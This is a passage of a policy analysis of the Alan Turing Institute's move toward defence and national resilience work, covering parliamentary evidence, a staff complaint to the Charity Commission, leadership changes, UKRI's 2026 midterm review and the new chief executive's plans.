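Crawford's general views are easier to establish, because he gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that November (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said bureaucracy was the main obstacle to developing military technology quickly. As an example, he said his colleagues had taken ten weeks to convert an air-to-air missile system so that Ukraine could fire it from the ground, when industry had said it would take more than a year. He thought Britain should work out which capabilities it must own outright and which it could safely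 share with allies. He also saw a British advantage in training autonomous systems in simulated battles, which is close to what the institute does with simulated air traffic.

He did not discuss the institute, so none of this shows what he recommended to it. He told the committee that he had left the Ministry of Defence the week before, after 34 years, and was working for a defence start-up, Tiberius Aerospace. His experience was highly relevant to the board's question, but readers of his advice should know that by the month it was due he had moved to a company in the same field.

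### Was defence the right priority?

The argument from national need starts with the military threat. Louis Mosley, head of the British arm of the software company Palantir, told the BBC that the country was in an "AI arms race" with its adversaries and should put all its resources into staying ahead. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so Mosley had a commercial interest in the argument, but the government's defence review also recommended using much more AI in the forces.

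A related argument is that Britain needs its own AI because someone abroad could cut off the systems it relies on. George Williamson, who now leads the institute, made this argument in October 2026, as Stan reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but it is less clear what a body with a core grant of about £20m a year can do about it. The government set up a separate sovereign AI unit with up to £500m, five times the institute's five-year grant. When peers asked about sovereign AI in September 2025, Vallance listed that unit and several other bodies. He did not mention the institute until Lord Fox pointed out that he had left it out.

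The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told the same parliamentary committee that sovereign capability includes being able to "understand, test and govern" AI systems as well as to own them. This definition would give a smaller body more to do. The Turing Institute could afford to do some of this work, though the AI Security Institute already tests the most advanced models.

The government also argued for focus and value for money. Vallance told the Lords that the institute had been "spread thinly", and in September he wrote that it still needed to move further from a broad portfolio to a focused one. He was right that it had been spread thinly, but that supports having fewer projects more than it supports choosing defence, and the institute had already cut three quarters of its projects under a strategy with three themes. The better reason for choosing defence was that the institute seemed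 to be good at it. Even harsh critics such as Johnson and Chalmers had exempted that work from their criticism, and the institute already had partnerships with GCHQ and the military.

Opponents replied that a single theme was too narrow for a national institute. A member of staff who had consulted colleagues told Times Higher Education that AI's value lies in its range of uses, and that a national institute should work on other national priorities too. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, warned that the shift could exclude many academics and that people might stop seeing the institute as the national one. Chalmers dismissed much of the protest as complaints from staff whose projects had been cut, but this does not answer Sellahewa's objection, since he worked elsewhere.

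The objection has some support from Anthony Finkelstein, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. He told the committee that Britain might concentrate its research spending too much and lose technologies on the fringes that security would later need. He named the social and behavioural sciences as a British strength that could help national security. He was talking about research in general, but the institute was reducing its own work on society and policy at the time.

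Ministers responded to fears for health and environment research by pointing to Turing 2.0. When a peer asked about protecting non-defence funding in November 2025, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that defence was one of three grand challenges and that the new infrastructure mission sat within that framework, according to Parallel Parliament. She did not promise any money for the other two challenges, and she welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on defence. Doubts about the reassurance proved justified five months later, when the 2026 midterm review recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core.

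Clement-Jones argued that the country needed a body that could give dispassionate advice on the ethics and regulation of AI, and that the institute would now find this hard to do. He did not object to defence work as such, but thought it extraordinary, and "a perversion" of the institute's original mission, to make it almost the only business. He also suspected that ministers were using the defence focus as cover for the institute's wider failures. The government's best answer on advice is that it can get it elsewhere, including from the researchers who moved to universities. But scattered academics have less access to ministers than a national institute does, and no standing duty to answer their questions.

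An opinion article on Lib Dem Voice, *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*, proposed a separate defence AI institute instead. It argued that security research needs specialist oversight, and that mixing it into a public research body weakens transparency and trust. A new body would have avoided many of the disputes at the Turing, but it would have needed time, money and staff, and would have had to rebuild partnerships that the Turing had spent years developing.

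On independence, DSIT's spokesperson argued that because the institute relied heavily on public funding, it was fair for the department to have "some kind of input" on its future. Few people would dispute that a funder can decide what it pays for, but Kyle also wanted a say in who ran the charity and what became of its other work, including research partly funded by companies and foundations. The trustees had to decide whether agreeing served the charity's purpose, which is to educate the public in data science. Published research on cyber-defence plainly can serve that purpose. Secret work for an intelligence agency is harder to justify, and the trustees will have more to explain if the institute does more of it.

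## The regulator, the new leadership and the funder's 2026 reviews

In August 2025 the trustees agreed to step up defence work, and the press reported that some staff had complained to the Charity Commission about the institute. By April 2026 the chief executive had stepped down, the chair had resigned and UKRI wanted the institute to adopt a single mission.

### The complaint to the Charity Commission

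The staff's complaint raised eight concerns, according to *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations* (Faragher, 2025). One was that the government might withdraw its £100m and cause the institute to collapse. Civil Society cites a Guardian report that the complaint also covered governance and internal culture. The staff told the BBC that they had complained anonymously "due to a well-founded fear of retaliation".

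Their worry about money was reasonable, given the conditions in Kyle's letter and the size of the institute's reserves. But the Charity Commission cannot control what a funder does, and could only consider whether the trustees were managing the risk properly.

The institute replied that nobody had notified it of a complaint and that it had not seen the staff's letter. It defended the restructuring, saying that moving from many separate projects to a few missions required "substantial organisational change", and cited the outcome of the earlier complaint to UKRI. It did not address the allegations about culture. It could not easily have answered them without reading the letter, but its board had known since the staff letter of 2024 that many employees distrusted the managers.

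The Commission first assessed whether the concerns were a matter for a regulator. By 5 September it had opened a regulatory compliance case, as Civil Society reported in *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). In such a case the Commission examines whether trustees have met their duties under charity law. It does not settle internal disputes, as the law firm Withers explains in *Charity Commission concludes compliance case into Sentebale*, about a dispute at another charity.

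This limited what the staff could hope for. An employee may care most about whether a manager behaved badly, but the regulator is more interested in whether the board had a sound way of finding out about bad behaviour and dealing with it.

### Advice, but no inquiry

According to the jobs site AcademicJobs, the Commission closed the case in March 2026, giving the trustees formal advice on their duties but not opening a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation.

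The Charity Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) describes several compliance cases that ended much worse for the charity than this one did. The Commission banned a trustee of a Nottingham charity from trusteeship for three years over a sermon. It found mismanagement at two Church of England bodies that had handled allegations against a bishop poorly, and gave each an official warning. It also found mismanagement at Sentebale, and gave the trustees a plan of action to follow.

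The closest comparison is World Vision UK, an international development charity accused of having a "toxic" and "hostile" workplace. The Commission closed that case in February 2026, also with advice to the trustees, and said it was assured that the charity had taken steps to address the concerns, according to Civil Society's *Regulator ends intervention at international development charity* (2026). The similar outcome does not mean the Commission reached the same view of the institute.

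Formal advice tells trustees what the regulator expects, and they cannot safely ignore it, although it is not a finding that they broke the law. In the Nottingham case, the Commission treated failure to follow its earlier advice as misconduct or mismanagement. The advice to the institute could therefore matter more if similar complaints arise later and the board has not acted on it.

The Commission's formal advice on trustees' duties did not decide whether each allegation was true, so neither the trustees nor the staff can claim that the Commission upheld or rejected all eight concerns. The trustees can fairly say that the Commission looked into the complaint and did not escalate it, and the staff that it would have had little reason to give formal advice to a board that was doing everything well.

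The absence of an inquiry is also only limited evidence in the trustees' favour. In the year to March 2026 the Commission concluded 4,996 cases about concerns at charities, including compliance cases and initial assessments, but opened only 69 statutory inquiries. Most charities that attract a complaint never face an inquiry, including some with real faults.

The outcome is even weaker evidence of whether the move to defence was wise. In December 2025 the Commission's chief executive, David Holdsworth, said publicly that it was not the regulator's role to second-guess trustees who make tough financial decisions within the law. Under that approach, a board that decides properly can close good projects and lose its staff's confidence without breaching its duties.

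More detail would help, but the Charity Commission publishes concluding statements on cases short of an inquiry only "exceptionally", according to its *Case concluding statements*. One test is whether the case is of significant public interest, and a dispute over the running of a national institute that depends on public money would seem to pass it.

### A new chief executive

Jean Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025, while the Commission was looking into the complaint. She said she had put a new strategy in place and overseen a major reorganisation, and that with that work ending, it was "the right time for new leadership". She planned to stay until the reorganisation finished later that year. Gurr, the chair, thanked her for making the institute's priorities "streamlined and focused", according to Times Higher Education.

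Her explanation is plausible, since the restructuring was due to finish that autumn. It is probably incomplete, because she was already under pressure from Kyle's letter and the staff's declaration of no confidence. No public evidence shows that anyone forced her out.

The brief for her successor closely followed Kyle's request. The board wanted someone to deepen the institute's work with defence and security partners, pick specific areas of research and strengthen defence expertise among its leaders, including on the board, according to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*. Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, led the institute in the interim.

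The board chose George Williamson as chief executive. He had run His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which builds equipment for Britain's spy agencies, and had not yet started his new job when UKRI announced the results of its review in April 2026. His background suits the role. The Centre for British Progress had called for a chief executive with defence experience, and critics had complained that the institute had too few people from outside academia. But the institute still needs university researchers, and it is unclear whether he can win them over.

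### The search for a chair

Gurr, who had chaired the board since July 2022, resigned on 1 April 2026, according to AcademicJobs. The Commission had closed its case shortly before, and news of UKRI's critical review came a day later. The dates alone do not show that either the Commission's advice or the review caused him to leave.

The board was still looking for a permanent chair that summer. The institute advertised a paid post of about 30 days a year, initially for three years, with a deadline of 27 July. The chair would need security clearance and enough standing to deal with senior people in government. Candidates had to understand what AI means for defence and national security, but needed only "a demonstrable interest" in data science and AI. When the institute advertised for more trustees in September, it named Williamson as part of its new leadership but did not name a new chair.

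The board's priorities changed between its two searches for trustees in 2026. In the first, which closed in June, the Alan Turing Institute mainly wanted people who could handle accounts, chair the audit or pay committee, manage staff or serve as deputy chair. Defence experience ranked lower, alongside environmental research and work in private AI companies. By September it was looking for one specialism in defence, security and national resilience and another in managing people, according to its *Appointment of Non-Executive Director and Member of the Board of Trustees*.

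The interest in managing people is sensible, given that the institute's staff had complained to the regulator. Unlike the chair, these trustees would be unpaid, and the institute expected about twenty days a year from each of them, which is enough time to question managers properly but not to do their jobs.

### The 2026 midterm review

UKRI's midterm review examined whether the institute was delivering the "focus, performance and strategic contribution" expected of a national institute. UKRI announced that the institute had strong foundations and good science, but that its "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". The headline of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) is harsher than the findings, because the panel did not call the institute as a whole unsatisfactory or find its research poor.

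The panel made five main recommendations:

1. a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core;
2. stronger governance, and a more open way of choosing priorities;
3. the return of outside scientific advice and scrutiny;
4. closer work with the institute's main stakeholders, including places for them on the board;
5. a framework for judging value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

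The first recommendation goes further than Kyle's letter or the October 2025 programme, which both allowed other themes. Under a single mission, the institute would have to justify health and environmental research by what it adds to the country's resilience.

An independent panel reached a similar conclusion to Kyle's, which gives his policy some support. But the review partly tested whether the institute was aligned with national need, and ministers had already told the institute what they thought the nation needed. Kyle's former department also funds UKRI, which commissioned the review. A panel working to those terms was more likely to recommend a greater focus on defence than to question it.

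The case for outside scientific scrutiny is stronger, and grows as the institute does more security work. Far fewer people can check a tool built for an intelligence agency than a published sea ice forecast, so the institute needs some independent scientists with permission to examine such work. The panel wrote of "reinstating" outside scientific advice, which implies that the institute once had it and let it lapse.

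Giving stakeholders places on the board could be awkward, because the 2024 reforms had only recently curbed the founding universities' power over it. If the new places go to defence departments or other large customers, the institute may again have trustees with interests of their own. The new trustees would have a legal duty to put the charity first, but the university trustees who held the vetoes had the same duty.

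The fifth recommendation makes the verdict on value for money harder to interpret. If the institute and EPSRC still needed to agree on a framework, they presumably had no shared way of measuring value when the panel judged it unsatisfactory. The 2023 panel had a similar problem, and by April 2026 the first two years of the new grant, worth about £37m, had passed. Both the institute and EPSRC, which set the terms of the grant, deserve criticism for this.

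The panel was also judging the institute in the middle of a reorganisation, so "not yet" may have been a fair description. The institute had announced its new programme only five months earlier, and its next chief executive had yet to arrive.

### The September plan and the November report

UKRI gave Williamson and the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and "critical success factors", the results by which others could judge it. UKRI would help develop the plan, which would then be independently assessed. Charlotte Deane, the UKRI official responsible for AI, said the funder was "prepared to make difficult changes where they are needed in the national interest", but she did not threaten to end the grant.

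Neither the plan nor the success factors appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute promised something measurable, such as a tool in daily use at a power company, or something easier to claim, such as closer partnerships. This was at least the second time in three years that a review had led to such a demand, since the 2023 panel had also asked for milestones.

The next public assessment was better. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that a midterm academic review found the institute on the right trajectory and, as of 30 November, making "positive progress" on value for money.

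This may have been the independent assessment that UKRI had promised. The timing fits, as it came about two months after the plan was due. But Times Higher Education calls it a midterm review, the name of the exercise that UKRI reported in April, so it could instead be a further stage of that review. In either case, "positive progress" means that the institute is improving, not that it now gives satisfactory value for money.

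Kyle also wrote in his letter that the reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026–27 onwards, Civil Society reported. That will be hard to achieve, because the core grant is due to rise every year until 2028–29 and the most obvious customers for defence research are part of the state. The institute could rely less on EPSRC and still depend just as much on government. To reduce that dependence, it would need more money from companies, foundations or foreign partners, some of which may be more interested in health or climate than in defence.

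### Williamson's plans

Williamson said in an October 2026 interview with the Guardian, which Stan summarised, that his main focus would be "national resilience", including protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. This is broader than military research. It covers a power cut caused by hackers, whether or not the armed forces are involved, and on a generous reading it also covers floods.

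Williamson argued that Britain should have some AI it needs nobody's permission to use, because political and commercial pressures could leave it without access when it wanted it. In June, for example, the US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. He was also worried about control, because AI is now built into defence, infrastructure and healthcare, and users often cannot inspect the systems they rely on.

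He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, but suggested that it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups and be ambitious "without trying to copy what frontier labs are doing". This is a more realistic aim than building a British rival to ChatGPT. The institute's engineers showed with their 2025 health model that they can make a small model work well on a narrow task.

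It would only partly solve the problem he described, though. A small model may be a good substitute for a frontier model in one job, such as sorting patients' symptoms, but not across the many jobs that people now give frontier models. Start-ups can also download models that other organisations have released and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot switch them off. The institute would need to offer something more, such as training data that users can inspect or a promise of long-term support. Support costs money every year, and a body that has just closed most of its projects should be careful about committing to it.

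Williamson was also sceptical about predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, and said he had not seen convincing evidence for the percentages that some people in the industry quote. He has a point, because the percentages are mostly personal judgements and there is no record of similar events from which to calculate them. But weak evidence for a particular percentage doesn't show that the risk is negligible. His view probably matters less for policy than it would if he ran the AI Security Institute.

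### What remains of health and climate

Health seems to be no longer a main theme. Claridge reported that it was among the priorities of the October 2025 programme, but by mid-2026 the institute described its purpose in recruitment advertisements as strengthening national resilience across "defence, national security, climate, and the protection of critical national infrastructure". It used almost the same words in the searches for trustees and for a chair, so it probably left health out deliberately.

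The jobs listed beside those advertisements point the same way. In May and June the recent vacancies included five in the environment directorate and none in defence. In July there were four in defence and two in environment, and in September four in defence and none in environment. None of the three lists had a post in a health directorate. These were only the latest vacancies, so they are a rough guide to hiring and a poor guide to the size of each team. (All four of the September defence posts were in Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters.)

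When Innes resigned, the institute said that selected health and environment projects would continue, and Williamson named healthcare among the areas where Britain should not depend on systems it cannot control. Work on digital hearts could continue for years with outside grants. But a researcher who wanted to start a new health project in 2026 would have had less reason than before to do it at the institute.

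Climate research has survived better, perhaps because it is easier to describe as resilience. Forecasts of storms and sea ice help a country prepare for danger. The mission to cut carbon emissions is harder to describe that way. The wording of the advertisements allows for it, but the panel's demand for a single mission may rule it out.

### Whether ministers still want this

Kendall, who succeeded Kyle after he wrote his letter, kept the policy. By November 2026 Britain had a new government under Andy Burnham, which was asserting its own views on research, according to Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026). It is unclear whether Burnham's ministers have formally adopted Kyle's demand.

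The policy now depends less on whether they do. UKRI has committed to implementing the review's recommendations, the institute has a chief executive with a background in security, and it has been recruiting trustees with defence expertise. A minister who wanted a broader institute would have to reverse all of this and probably find money for the work the institute has given up. The next natural opportunity to do so is the decision on what follows the current grant, which ends in 2029.
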